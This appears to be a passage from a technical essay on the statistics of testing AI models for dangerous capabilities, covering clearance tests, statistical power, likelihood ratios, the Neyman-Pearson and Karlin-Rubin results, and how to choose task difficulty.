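|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0.557 | 0.226 |
| 46 | 1 | 0.765 | 0.323 |
| 61 | 2 | 0.877 | 0.406 |
| 179 | 11 | 1.000 | 0.813 |

Before testing, evaluators have to choose the number of trials and how many successes to allow. Suppose they plan 29 trials with no successes allowed, see one success, and extend the run to 46 trials with one success allowed. A model at the threshold now has two chances to pass, and its probability of being falsely cleared is 7.2%, although that probability is below 5% for each test on its own.

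### Power near the threshold

The last row of the table is the shortest test with at least 80% power for a model at half the threshold rate. Evaluators can estimate such numbers without searching through binomial tables. NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives a formula by treating the count as approximately normally distributed. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power at a true rate p₁, it is

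n ≈ [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

The two square roots measure how much the outcome of a single trial varies at the threshold and at the true rate. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for 5% size and 80% power. For p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.05, the formula gives 183 trials, close to the exact 179. It gives about 1,300 trials for a true rate of 0.08 and about 5,400 for 0.09, because halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples n.

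Confidence bounds tighten just as slowly. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives sample sizes for a problem that truly affects 5% of animals. Inspectors need to examine 312 animals to expect a 95% upper bound of 7.5%, 1,564 for a bound of 6%, and 21,716 for a bound of 5.25%.

*Safety Cases* (2024) holds that developers who argue from a model's inability must show a large margin of safety, because better tools could make the model dangerous after release. A margin is also useful in practice, because without one, even a model that is below the threshold is unlikely to pass a test with a feasible sample size.

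Evaluators should also choose the rate p₁ before they see the results. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls it a fallacy to compute power from the observed effect, since the answer only restates the significance level of the result. In a run without successes, the observed rate is zero, and any test that can clear a model at all has power 1 at p = 0. That figure doesn't show how likely the test is to clear a harmless model that occasionally succeeds.

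### Published findings of absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats a claim that a model lacks a capability as a clearance test. It derives exact tests, power curves, a test that can stop early, and corrections for testing several capabilities. It applies these tools to published data and finds that several widely cited negative results are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

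Most policies give no number, so someone has to infer the implied success rate. A developer could object that it meant a higher rate than the critics assumed, but it would then have to say what rate it meant. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes a related, non-statistical complaint that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

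A test with no successes can also show that a single attempt is unlikely to succeed without showing that repeated attempts would fail. An attacker can try many times, and a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what one published set of failures implies about repeated attempts. The results came from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who tested two Gemini models on "Implement paper", one of several tasks related to whether an AI agent could spread on its own. They divided the task into four milestones and started the models ten times from a prepared state at each one. Every unguided run failed, and they put the probability of completing the whole task in one trial below 1 in 2,700.

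The reanalysis starts from the 40 failures. If the success rate were the same at every milestone, a rate of 8.8% would produce 40 failures in a row with probability 2.5%, so at 97.5% confidence the record rules out anything higher. At 8.8%, an agent passes all four milestones in succession about once in 16,600 tries. How much repeated attempts add to the risk depends on what happens after a failure:

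- If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The record then keeps the probability of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact calculation, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total. The same record then supports at most 10 attempts.

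An agent that can save its files may well be closer to the second case. Both figures rest on the assumption that attempts from the prepared states succeed at least as often as attempts from states the agent reaches on its own. The milestone tests cannot show whether this is true. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates understated success on complete tasks.

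An evaluator can also read the same record too pessimistically. Ten failures at one milestone give an upper bound of 31% on the success rate at that milestone alone, and multiplying four such bounds gives 0.9%, or 1 in 110. This is about 150 times the joint figure of 1 in 16,600, because it assumes the worst case at all four milestones at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way.

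### Clean benchmark results

Safety benchmarks usually have more trials than capability evaluations, since a computer can send a model thousands of prompts and score the answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a benchmark run with no harmful outputs should change someone's mind. Each prompt is one trial. The calculation compares a model that has an elevated harm rate p to a safer model with rate rp. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, so the safer model produces harmful outputs half as often.

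A clean run of n prompts has probability (1 − p)ⁿ for the riskier model and (1 − rp)ⁿ for the safer one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

A clean run multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by Λ₀. On AdvBench, a widely used benchmark with 520 prompts, a clean run gives Λ₀ = 0.07 when p = 0.01, which lowers a 50% probability that the model is the riskier one to about 7%. When p = 0.001, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. Clean runs are less informative when the harm is rarer, because even the riskier model would probably produce one.

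Kaur turns this into sample sizes:

| What the clean run has to achieve | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of missing the harm below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Cutting the odds tenfold takes more prompts than a 5% test because the likelihood ratio also depends on how often a safer model would pass, whereas the size of a test depends only on models at or above the threshold. At 299 prompts, the riskier model produces no successes 5% of the time and the safer model produces none 22% of the time, so a run without successes cuts the odds by a factor of about 4.5. The factor would be about 20 if the safer model always passed.

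A run of N prompts without successes can cut the odds to a chosen fraction τ only if the harm rate is high enough. Kaur puts the minimum rate at about −ln(τ)/(N(1 − r)). With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, even halving the odds is impossible if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare. The minimum is much higher for expensive capability tests. A developer that can afford only 50 trials cannot cut the odds tenfold unless the riskier model's success rate is at least about 9%.

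The success rate, p, depends on both the model and what evaluators count as a success. Counting borderline answers raises p and can make a category practical to test again. Testing a necessary step instead of a whole attack has the same effect.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has one harmful output. The two are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), or 0.00133 for 520 prompts. Below this rate, a run with one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean run. With p = 0.001, for example, it multiplies the odds of the riskier model by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77.

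Above the crossing point, a clean run is stronger evidence than one harmful output, but both can favour the safer model. Kaur's example is a harm rate of 1%, where the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence. At that rate, the riskier model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three, so seeing just one also favours the safer model and cuts the odds of the riskier one to about a seventh of what they were. Kaur points out that a single harmful output starts to favour the safer model at twice the crossing rate. The clean run therefore outweighs a harmful output that favours the riskier model only at harm rates between about 0.0013 and 0.0027.

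A single success still matters when the question is whether a model can do something at all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Kaur reaches a similar result by comparing a capable model with one that could never produce the output. If the procedure wrongly reports such an output 1% of the time, one reproduced output multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. One success in 520 trials can therefore be excellent evidence that the success rate isn't zero, even if it is weak evidence that the rate exceeds 1%.

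### What eight benchmarks can detect

Kaur calculates the power of eight evaluation suites to detect that one model has half the harm rate of another. When the higher rate is 1%, power is 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), the lowest of the eight, 22.6% for AdvBench, and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 questions), the highest. Reaching 80% power at that rate would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. When the higher rate is 8%, half the suites have enough power. A single model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful responses on 520 prompts.

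These figures come from the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so they don't measure how well anyone designed the suites. The power figures are for comparing two models, while the 59.4% is for bounding the rate of one. Kaur notes that a suite can be too small for the comparison and large enough for the bound, citing the 299 clean prompts that rule out a 1% rate. That is true, but a model with a rate of 0.5% would produce a clean run of 299 only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a model is below 1%, evaluators need about 2,000 prompts. The comparison still takes nearly four times as many, about 7,400 across both models, because evaluators have to estimate two unknown rates instead of comparing one with a fixed number.

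Most of the suites measure propensity, meaning whether a model complies with a harmful request. XSTest measures needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes dangerous-capability evaluations as measuring performance on tasks chosen to show whether a system is near a capability threshold. A model that could guide someone through making a weapon but refuses every request would have no successes on AdvBench. Kaur's formulas still work if each trial is an attempt at a capability task, but a developer cannot use the audit to determine whether its biology or cyber evaluations are large enough.

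### Setting the evidence standard from costs

A size of 5% is a convention, and nothing about weapons or hacking singles it out. Kaur derives a standard from the harm of each mistake instead. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a harmless one, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model does less expected harm than delaying it if

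P(dangerous | data) × L ≤ P(harmless | data)

which means that the odds after testing must be at most 1/L. Those odds are O₀ multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be no higher than

τ = 1/(L × O₀)

The required evidence therefore becomes stronger as a wrongful release becomes more costly and as the danger becomes more plausible before testing.

If the ratio L is 50, as before, and evaluators think there is a one-in-five chance that the model is dangerous, then O₀ is 0.25 and τ is 1/12.5, or 0.08. If a dangerous model has a success rate of 0.10 and a harmless one 0.02, each failed trial multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.98, or 0.918, and 0.918ⁿ first falls below 0.08 at n = 30. The developer therefore needs 30 trials without a success, one more than the 5% test requires.

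A success multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.02 = 5. One success in 50 trials gives a ratio of 0.077, which is still low enough for release, and two successes give 0.42, which is not. The cost calculation therefore gives the same cut-off as the 5% test on 50 trials, and it does so whenever L × O₀ is between about 2.4 and 13. If evaluators thought danger and harmlessness equally likely, L × O₀ would be 50, and a single success in 50 trials would be enough to block release. A developer that uses the 5% test is implicitly accepting a range of costs and prior odds.

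The example allows only two success rates, but a real model could have any rate between them. A fuller analysis spreads the prior probability over all possible rates and weighs the expected harm at each. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend this kind of analysis when nobody has yet observed the event. They also warn that using a 95% upper bound as a cautious estimate in a decision can backfire.

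L and O₀ require different kinds of judgement, and there is little reason for the same people to set both. Setting L means weighing harm to the public against losses that fall partly on the developer and partly on users who have to wait. A developer that sets L is therefore deciding how much risk other people should bear for its revenue. A legislature or regulator has a better claim to make that choice, because it answers to both groups and can set one figure for each threshold without knowing anything about a particular model. But the public is more likely to blame a regulator for a disaster than for delayed benefits, which may lead the regulator to set L too high.

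The prior odds, O₀, are a forecast. The developer usually has the best information for making it, such as earlier models' results and the details of training, but also has a motive to guess low. If L is 50, anyone who puts the prior odds at 1 in 50 or less can release the model without running any trials. Independent forecasters with access to the developer's information could set the odds before testing begins. Relying only on the record of earlier models would be risky, since the concern about a new model is that it may be more capable than they were.

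Kaur recommends that developers publish τ, the L and O₀ behind it, and the likelihood ratio. Readers who disagree with the developer's odds can then substitute their own. Only the product L × O₀ affects the standard, so people who disagree about both numbers may still agree on how much testing is enough. The number of extra trials a disagreement adds depends on the success rates. If two parties' products differ by a factor of ten, the more cautious party needs about 27 more clean trials when the rates are 0.10 and 0.02, but about 4,600 more when they are 0.001 and 0.0005. A developer can therefore test to the stricter standard when successes are common, but when they are rare, the choice of L and O₀ may determine whether any feasible test could justify release.

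## When one test is best at every ability level

Every clearance test so far counts the successes and clears the model if there are few enough. Evaluators could use the same 50 results differently, for example by clearing the model if it fails the first 32 trials and ignoring the other 18. A model at the threshold of p = 0.10 fails the first 32 with probability 0.90³² = 0.034, so this rule has practically the same size as clearing on 0 or 1 successes in 50. But it clears a model with p = 0.02 only 52% of the time, compared with 74% for the counting rule. If the trials are independent and share a single success rate, no rule of the same size is more likely than the counting rule to clear a model whose success rate is below the threshold. The proof starts from a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933.

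### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The lemma concerns two point hypotheses, each of which fixes the success rate at one value. Suppose the null hypothesis is p = 0.10 and the alternative is p = 0.02. Each possible result x has probability P₀(x) under the null hypothesis and P₁(x) under the alternative. A test is a choice of the results on which to clear the model. Its size is the sum of P₀ over those results, and its power is the sum of P₁ over them.

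Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, compare this to shopping on a limited budget. A buyer who wants the most for the money ranks items by value per dollar and works down the list. In a test, P₀ is the price of including a result and P₁ is its value, so the ranking is by the likelihood ratio

r(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x)

This is the inverse of the ratio in the previous section, which had the riskier model in the numerator. For any constant c ≥ 0, consider the test that clears the model when r(x) > c and does not clear it when r(x) < c. By the lemma, no test of the same or smaller size has higher power.

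The proof is short. In the version that Mao (2022), in *Hypothesis Testing*, gives, φ(x) is 1 if the likelihood-ratio test clears the model on result x and 0 if it doesn't, and φ*(x) describes any competing test in the same way. For every x,

[φ(x) − φ*(x)] × [P₁(x) − cP₀(x)] ≥ 0

If the second bracket is positive, r(x) is above c, so φ(x) = 1 and the first bracket cannot be negative. If the second bracket is negative, φ(x) = 0 and the first bracket cannot be positive. Adding up over all results and rearranging gives

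Σ[φ(x) − φ*(x)]P₁(x) ≥ c × Σ[φ(x) − φ*(x)]P₀(x)

The left side is the power of the likelihood-ratio test minus the power of its competitor. The right side is c times the difference between their sizes, which is at least zero because the competitor's size is no larger. So the competitor cannot have more power. It can differ from the likelihood-ratio test only by dropping results that contribute more than c units of power per unit of size and adding results that contribute less, or by swapping results that contribute exactly c.

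### The best test on 50 trials

A particular sequence of 50 results with k successes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, regardless of the order in which the successes came. The likelihood ratio is therefore

r(k) = (0.02/0.10)ᵏ × (0.98/0.90)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 70.7 × 0.184ᵏ

Each additional success multiplies the ratio by 0.184:

| Successes | Probability at p = 0.10 | Probability at p = 0.02 | Likelihood ratio |
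|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.364 | 70.7 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.372 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.186 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.015 | 0.08 |

The best test clears models whose results are at the top of the table, and c determines how far down it goes. For any c between 2.4 and 13.0, it clears a model with 0 or 1 successes, which is the test used since the first section. No test of size 0.034 or less can clear a model with p = 0.02 more than 74% of the time. The 32-trial rule does worse because it blocks a model whose only success came in trial 10 but clears one whose only success came in trial 40, although the two results are equally strong evidence. It also clears models that failed the first 32 trials and then succeeded several times.

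Evaluators don't know that a harmless model's success rate is 0.02. Suppose it is some other rate p₁ below 0.10. One more success now multiplies the likelihood ratio by

[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [0.10/0.90]

which is the odds of success at p₁ divided by the odds at the threshold. This factor is 0.47 for p₁ = 0.05 and 0.89 for p₁ = 0.09, and it is below 1 for every rate under 0.10. The ranking of results is therefore the same for all of them: no successes, then one, then two. The cut-off is the same as well, because the size depends only on the probabilities at p = 0.10. Clearing on 0 or 1 successes is the most powerful test of its size against every lower rate at once, so it is uniformly most powerful (UMP). Evaluators still have to choose a rate p₁ to decide how many trials to run, but the choice has no effect on how they should judge the results.

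### Monotone likelihood ratios

Karlin and Rubin (1956) studied decisions in all problems that share this fixed ranking in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*. A family of distributions has a monotone likelihood ratio in a summary T of the data if, for any two abilities θ < θ′, the ratio P(x | θ′)/P(x | θ) never falls as T(x) rises. A higher T therefore never weakens the evidence for the higher ability. With 50 independent trials, T is the number of successes.

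The Karlin-Rubin theorem covers any such family. For a null hypothesis θ ≥ θ₀ against the alternative θ < θ₀, the UMP test clears the model when T is below a cut-off, which evaluators choose to get the required size at θ₀. An alarm test reverses the hypotheses and rejects when T is high.

The null hypothesis includes every model at or above the threshold θ₀, but evaluators only have to calculate the size at θ₀ itself. To see why, take any two abilities θ₁ < θ₂, and let β(θ) again be the probability of clearance. The cut-off test is a likelihood-ratio test for this pair too, so no test that clears the stronger model with the same probability can clear the weaker one with a higher probability. A test that ignores the data and clears every model with probability β(θ₂) matches the cut-off test on the stronger model, so the cut-off test must clear the weaker model at least that often, which means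 β(θ₁) ≥ β(θ₂). The probability of clearance therefore never rises with ability, and among models at or above the threshold it is highest at θ₀.

Lehmann and Romano also prove that, among all tests with the same probability of clearing a model at the threshold, the cut-off test has the lowest probability of clearing any model above it. At p = 0.15, the 50-trial test wrongly clears a model 0.29% of the time, and the 32-trial rule does so 0.55% of the time.

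Suppose that clearing a model causes a greater loss than restricting it when the model's ability is above the threshold, and a smaller loss when it is below. Lehmann and Romano show that for any decision rule, there is a cut-off rule whose expected loss is no higher at any ability. People who disagree about the losses may want different cut-offs, but none of them has a reason to stop using the count. Karlin and Rubin extend this to any finite number of actions, under conditions on the losses, so a policy that sorts models into "clear", "test further" and "raise the alarm" can use two cut-offs on the same count.

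Some distributions other than the binomial also have monotone likelihood ratios. For example, evaluators might draw 50 tasks without repeats from a benchmark of 500, each of which the model either can or cannot do. The results are slightly dependent, since each solvable task drawn leaves fewer in the pool. The likelihood ratio is still monotone in the number of successes, so clearing the model on few successes is still best. If the threshold is 50 solvable tasks out of 500, clearing on 0 or 1 successes has size 0.028, compared with 0.034 under the binomial formula.

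Abler models can tend to score higher without meeting this condition. Suppose evaluators score an attempt 0 for no progress, 1 for partial progress and 2 for completion. A weaker model gets these scores with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a stronger one with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, perhaps because a strong model that gets partway usually finishes. The stronger model is more likely to score at least 1 and more likely to score 2. But the weaker model is 1.5 times as likely as the stronger one to score 1, and 1.25 times as likely to score 0. Partial progress is therefore better evidence of weakness than no progress, so a rule that clears models with low scores isn't the best one at every size.

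### Randomising at the cut-off

The 50-trial test has size 0.034 because no whole-number cut-off reaches 0.05 exactly. These gaps are widest when there are few trials. *Hypothesis Tests II*, a chapter of online lecture notes, gives an example with two trials and a success rate of one half under the null hypothesis, in which the likelihood-ratio test can only have size 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1.

In its full form, the Neyman-Pearson test closes the gap with a lottery. It clears the model on 0 or 1 successes, and on exactly 2 successes it clears the model with probability

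γ = (0.05 − 0.0338)/0.0779 = 0.21

This brings the size to exactly 0.05. The power rises from 0.74 to 0.77 at p = 0.02 and from 0.28 to 0.33 at p = 0.05.

Using up the remaining 0.016 without a lottery can lead to absurd rules. A model at the threshold produces exactly 10 successes with probability 0.015, so a test that clears a model on 0, 1 or 10 successes stays within the 5% level. This test would clear a model with 10 successes but block one with 9, yet at p = 0.02 it is more powerful than clearing on 0 or 1, by about 1 in 20 million.

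According to Lehmann and Romano, practitioners typically choose a size that the test can reach exactly, rather than accept the lottery or a break in the ranking. A regulator would have good reason to avoid a lottery, because two developers with identical results could get different verdicts by chance, and the one that lost would have a strong incentive to ask for a retest.

Changing the number of trials is often a better remedy. The 46-trial test from the previous section, which allows one success, has size 0.048 and nearly as much power at p = 0.02 as the lottery. It is more powerful than the 50-trial test, but it also has a larger size, so this doesn't contradict the lemma.

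### From counts to weighted scores

Real evaluations usually mix tasks that differ in difficulty and discrimination, so the model doesn't have one success rate for all of them. Suppose evaluators know the response curve of every task and the curves have the two-parameter logistic form from the first section, with discrimination aᵢ and difficulty bᵢ for task i. Suppose also that for a model of given ability, results on different tasks are independent. Let uᵢ be 1 if the model succeeds on task i and 0 if it fails. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, multiplied the probabilities for the separate tasks and sorted the product into three factors:

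P(u | θ) = [∏(1 − Pᵢ(θ))] × exp(θΣaᵢuᵢ) × exp(−Σaᵢbᵢuᵢ)

The factor in square brackets depends on ability but not on the results, and the last factor depends on the results but not on ability. Only the middle factor connects the two, and it does so through a single number, the sum of the successes weighted by discrimination:

S = Σaᵢuᵢ

S is a sufficient statistic for θ, meaning that once evaluators know S, the rest of the results add no information about ability. *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher's description of such a statistic as summarising "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample".

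For two abilities θ < θ′, the last factor cancels from the likelihood ratio, leaving a constant times exp((θ′ − θ)S). This ratio always increases with S, so the Karlin-Rubin theorem applies. The UMP clearance test therefore clears the model when S is low enough, and the same test is most powerful at every ability below the threshold. This result depends on the curves having this form and being known. It generally fails if models can guess answers or evaluators have to estimate the difficulties.

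If all tasks have the same discrimination, S is a multiple of the number of successes, so the plain count is best again. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed this special case, and held that the raw score alone gives the best estimate of a person's ability. Birnbaum doubted that questions discriminate equally well. Using data from 3,805 people who took five English-language tests, he calculated the correlation between the result on each question and the total score. Within each test, these correlations had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12, whereas sampling error alone would have produced about 0.02. Safety benchmarks for language models seem to differ even more, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a roughly tenfold range of discriminations.

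Birnbaum also gives an extreme example with four questions that have discriminations of 100, 100, 1 and 1. The possible scores form three widely separated groups, starting at 0, 100 and 200. The two questions with a discrimination of 100 determine which group someone is in, and the other two only affect the order within it.

### An example with two discriminations

Suppose a test has ten tasks of difficulty b = 0, five with a = 1 and five with a = 2, and the ability threshold is θ₀ = 0. A model at the threshold has a 0.5 probability of success on each task. A weaker model with θ = −1 has a 0.27 probability of success on each task with a = 1 and 0.12 on each task with a = 2.

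The weighted score is S = X + 2Y, where X is the number of successes on the five tasks with a = 1 and Y is the number on the five with a = 2. At the threshold, all 1,024 patterns of success and failure are equally likely, and 56 of them have S ≤ 3. Exactly 56 also have a plain count of 2 or less. Both rules therefore have size 56/1,024, or 0.055, and a comparison between them is fair without a lottery:

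| True ability θ | Cleared if S ≤ 3 | Cleared if count ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.987 | 0.976 |
| −1 | 0.732 | 0.697 |
| −0.5 | 0.339 | 0.322 |
| 0 (threshold) | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 |

The weighted score clears more of the models below the threshold than the plain count does, and fewer of those above it. The two rules differ on only two kinds of result. The first is three successes on tasks with a = 1 and none on tasks with a = 2, where the score is 3 and the count is 3, so only the weighted rule clears the model. The second is two successes on tasks with a = 2 and none on the others, where the score is 4 and the count is 2, so only the plain count clears it. A model at the threshold produces each kind of result about 1% of the time. A model with θ = −1 produces the first 5.5% of the time and the second 2.0% of the time, so the weighted rule's total gain in power is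 3.5 percentage points. Because this gain is modest, a developer might reasonably prefer the plain count, which is easier to explain.

### Why difficulty does not affect the weights

It may seem strange that success on a very hard task adds no more to S than success on an easy one with the same discrimination. The reason is that a harder task makes success more informative and failure less so. Take two tasks with a = 1, one with b = 0 and one with b = 2, and compare a model at θ = 0 with one at θ = −1:

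| Result | Likelihood ratio, b = 0 | Likelihood ratio, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.500/0.269 = 1.86 | 0.119/0.047 = 2.51 |
| Failure | 0.500/0.731 = 0.68 | 0.881/0.953 = 0.92 |
| Success divided by failure | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Success on the harder task is stronger evidence of higher ability, but failure on it is weaker evidence of lower ability. Changing a failure into a success multiplies the likelihood ratio by e ≈ 2.72 on either task. In general the factor is exp(a(θ′ − θ)), which depends on the task's discrimination a but not on its difficulty b. When every model attempts the same tasks, their results differ only in which tasks they passed, so only discrimination affects the ranking.

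Difficulty does affect how often a model at the threshold gets each score, and so where the cut-off belongs. Suppose evaluators replace the ten tasks in the example with tasks of difficulty b = 1 and keep the rule S ≤ 3. A model at θ = 0 does as well on the new tasks as a model at θ = −1 did on the old ones, so evaluators using the rule would clear it 73% of the time. Lowering the cut-off can't fix this, because a model at the threshold fails all ten of the harder tasks 11% of the time. With tasks of difficulty b = −1, evaluators could clear models with scores up to 8 at a size of 0.024. An evaluator who gets the difficulties wrong can therefore rank every set of results correctly and still clear far too many dangerous models.

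### What "best" means

A UMP test has the highest power among tests that use the same data and statistical model and have the same or a smaller size. Changing the data, the model or the size can change which test is best.

The number of successes is the best summary for evaluators who have only yes-or-no results. If they also record how far each attempt got, they may find that, of two models with no successes in 50 trials, one always gave up at the first step and the other regularly reached the last. The theorem doesn't cover tests that use such records, and some of them could be considerably more powerful than a test based only on the number of successes.

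The statistical model may also be wrong. Birnbaum observes that assuming a particular rising curve for one task only defines the ability scale. Data can contradict the further assumption that the other tasks follow logistic curves on that scale. The optimality also depends on the exact shape of the curves. After rescaling, the logistic curve stays within 0.01 of a curve based on the normal distribution, but under the normal curve the best weights change with ability. Evaluators would need a great deal of data to tell the two curves apart. The weighted score probably loses little if the normal curve is right, at least on tasks that are neither far too easy nor far too hard for models near the threshold.

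Even when the statistical model is right, the best test can be poor. With ten trials and a threshold of p = 0.10, the best test of size 0.05 clears an AI model with probability 0.05/0.349, or 0.14, if it fails every trial, and never clears it if it succeeds in any. A model that can never succeed therefore has an 86% chance of staying restricted. The 50-trial test has a 28% chance of clearing a model at half the threshold rate, and no reanalysis of the same yes-or-no results can improve on that without increasing the size. Because the optimal power is a ceiling, evaluators who find it too low know before they start that they need more trials, more informative tasks or a different size.

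Lehmann and Romano suggest accepting a larger size when it isn't feasible to collect enough data for good power. In the 50-trial test, also clearing models with 2 successes would nearly double the power at half the threshold rate, to 0.54, but would more than triple the chance of clearing a model at the threshold. That may be sensible in research, where later studies can correct a false positive, but it is much harder to justify when the decision is whether to publish the weights of a model that may be dangerous.

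## Choosing tasks that separate models near the threshold

The 50-trial test has a 28% chance of clearing a model that succeeds at half the threshold rate. Better tasks can raise that chance, though no reanalysis of the same results can. Suppose the evaluators switch to easier tasks, on which a model at the threshold succeeds 50% of the time instead of 10%. The threshold is still the same level of ability. If the success curves are logistic and the old and new tasks have equal discrimination, the weaker model's odds of success are 9/19 of the threshold model's at any difficulty, so its success rate rises from 5% to 32%. A rule that clears models with 18 or fewer successes in 50 has size 0.032, about the same as before, and clears the weaker model 77% of the time. The gain is real only if the easier tasks draw on the same ability and the evaluators know how difficult they are.

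### The information in one task

Fisher information measures how much a task can contribute to an estimate of ability. Let u be 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The logarithm of the probability of the result is u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P), and for a logistic curve its slope with respect to θ is a(u − P). A success therefore pulls the estimate of ability upwards by a(1 − P), and a failure pulls it downwards by aP. At the model's true ability these pulls average zero, and the Fisher information is their variance:

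I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The information is highest when P is one half, which happens when the task's difficulty b equals θ. If a model is almost certain to fail a task, evaluators learn little from a failure, and they rarely see the success they would learn a lot from.

For a task with a = 1.5, the information at the threshold is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 if the task's difficulty equals the threshold. If the difficulty is two units above or below the threshold, P is 0.047 or 0.953 respectively, and the information falls to 0.10.

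Information adds up over independent tasks, so with n similar tasks that each provide information I, the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(nI). For an alarm test at the 5% level to have 80% power against a model one unit above the threshold, one unit must equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors. The test therefore needs about 2.49²/I, or 6.18/I, tasks, which is 11 if their difficulty is at the threshold and 61 if it is two units away.

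This approximation treats the information as constant between the threshold and the model's ability. Over a whole unit that is quite inaccurate, and the exact binomial figures depend on whether the misplaced tasks are too easy or too hard:

| Difficulty of the tasks | Information at the threshold | Tasks needed, approximate | Tasks needed, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units below the threshold | 0.10 | 61 | 131 |
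| At the threshold | 0.56 | 11 | 13 |
| Two units above the threshold | 0.10 | 61 | 29 |

On the hard tasks, the success rate rises from 4.7% for a model at the threshold to 18% for a model one unit above it, so 4 successes in 29 trials are enough for an alarm. On the easy tasks, it rises only from 95% to 99%, so an alarm test needs 131 trials. A clearance test against a model one unit below the threshold needs 131 trials on the hard tasks and 29 on the easy ones. Evaluators who can't set task difficulty exactly should therefore err towards hard tasks in an alarm test and easy tasks in a clearance test. The tasks in the original 50-trial test are too hard for a clearance test, since a model at the threshold succeeds only 10% of the time.

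Discrimination is squared in the information formula, so a task with a = 3 gives four times as much information at its own difficulty as one with a = 1.5. But its curve is also steeper, so two units away it gives only 0.02, less than a quarter of what the other task gives at that distance. Evaluators who choose tasks for high discrimination alone can get a worse test if their estimates of difficulty are poor.

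### Concentrating tasks or spreading them out

For a single yes-or-no decision, the calculation favours putting every task near the threshold. A developer may also want to know how far past the threshold a model is, perhaps because its policy has a second, higher threshold or because its safeguards were designed for a moderately capable model. Suppose it can afford 40 tasks with a = 1.5. It could put them all at the threshold, or put 20 there and 5 at each of one, two, three and four units above:

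| | All 40 at the threshold | 20 at the threshold, 20 above |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the threshold | 22.5 | 13.6 |
| Approximate power against a half-unit excess | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Information three units above the threshold | 1.0 | 7.2 |

Both tests would easily detect a model that jumps three units past the threshold. On the concentrated test, however, such a model solves all 40 tasks 64% of the time, and evaluators then cannot tell whether it is three units past the threshold or six. The spread-out test estimates its position with a standard error of about 0.4 units, but misses small crossings more often. The concentrated test seems better if the next threshold is far away or if every crossing triggers the same response.

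Bova and colleagues study a similar conflict over a longer period, during which AI systems become more dangerous and evaluators add tests as they go. The formula in the first section for the chance of detecting a crossing assumed that the tests are equally sensitive at every level. In the general version, the test sensitivity r(y) can vary with the danger level y. The tests detect a crossing only if the system passes at least one test between the threshold y* and its true level yₜ. To find the probability of that, one can cut this interval into thin slices of width dy. The tests in a slice miss the danger with probability 1 − r(y)dy, and the crossing goes undetected only if the tests in every slice miss it. Multiplying over the slices gives

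P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫r(y)dy), with the integral running from y* to yₜ

If the sensitivity is 2 and the system is 0.5 units past the threshold, the integral is 1 and the probability of detection is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. The formula does not include tests below the threshold.

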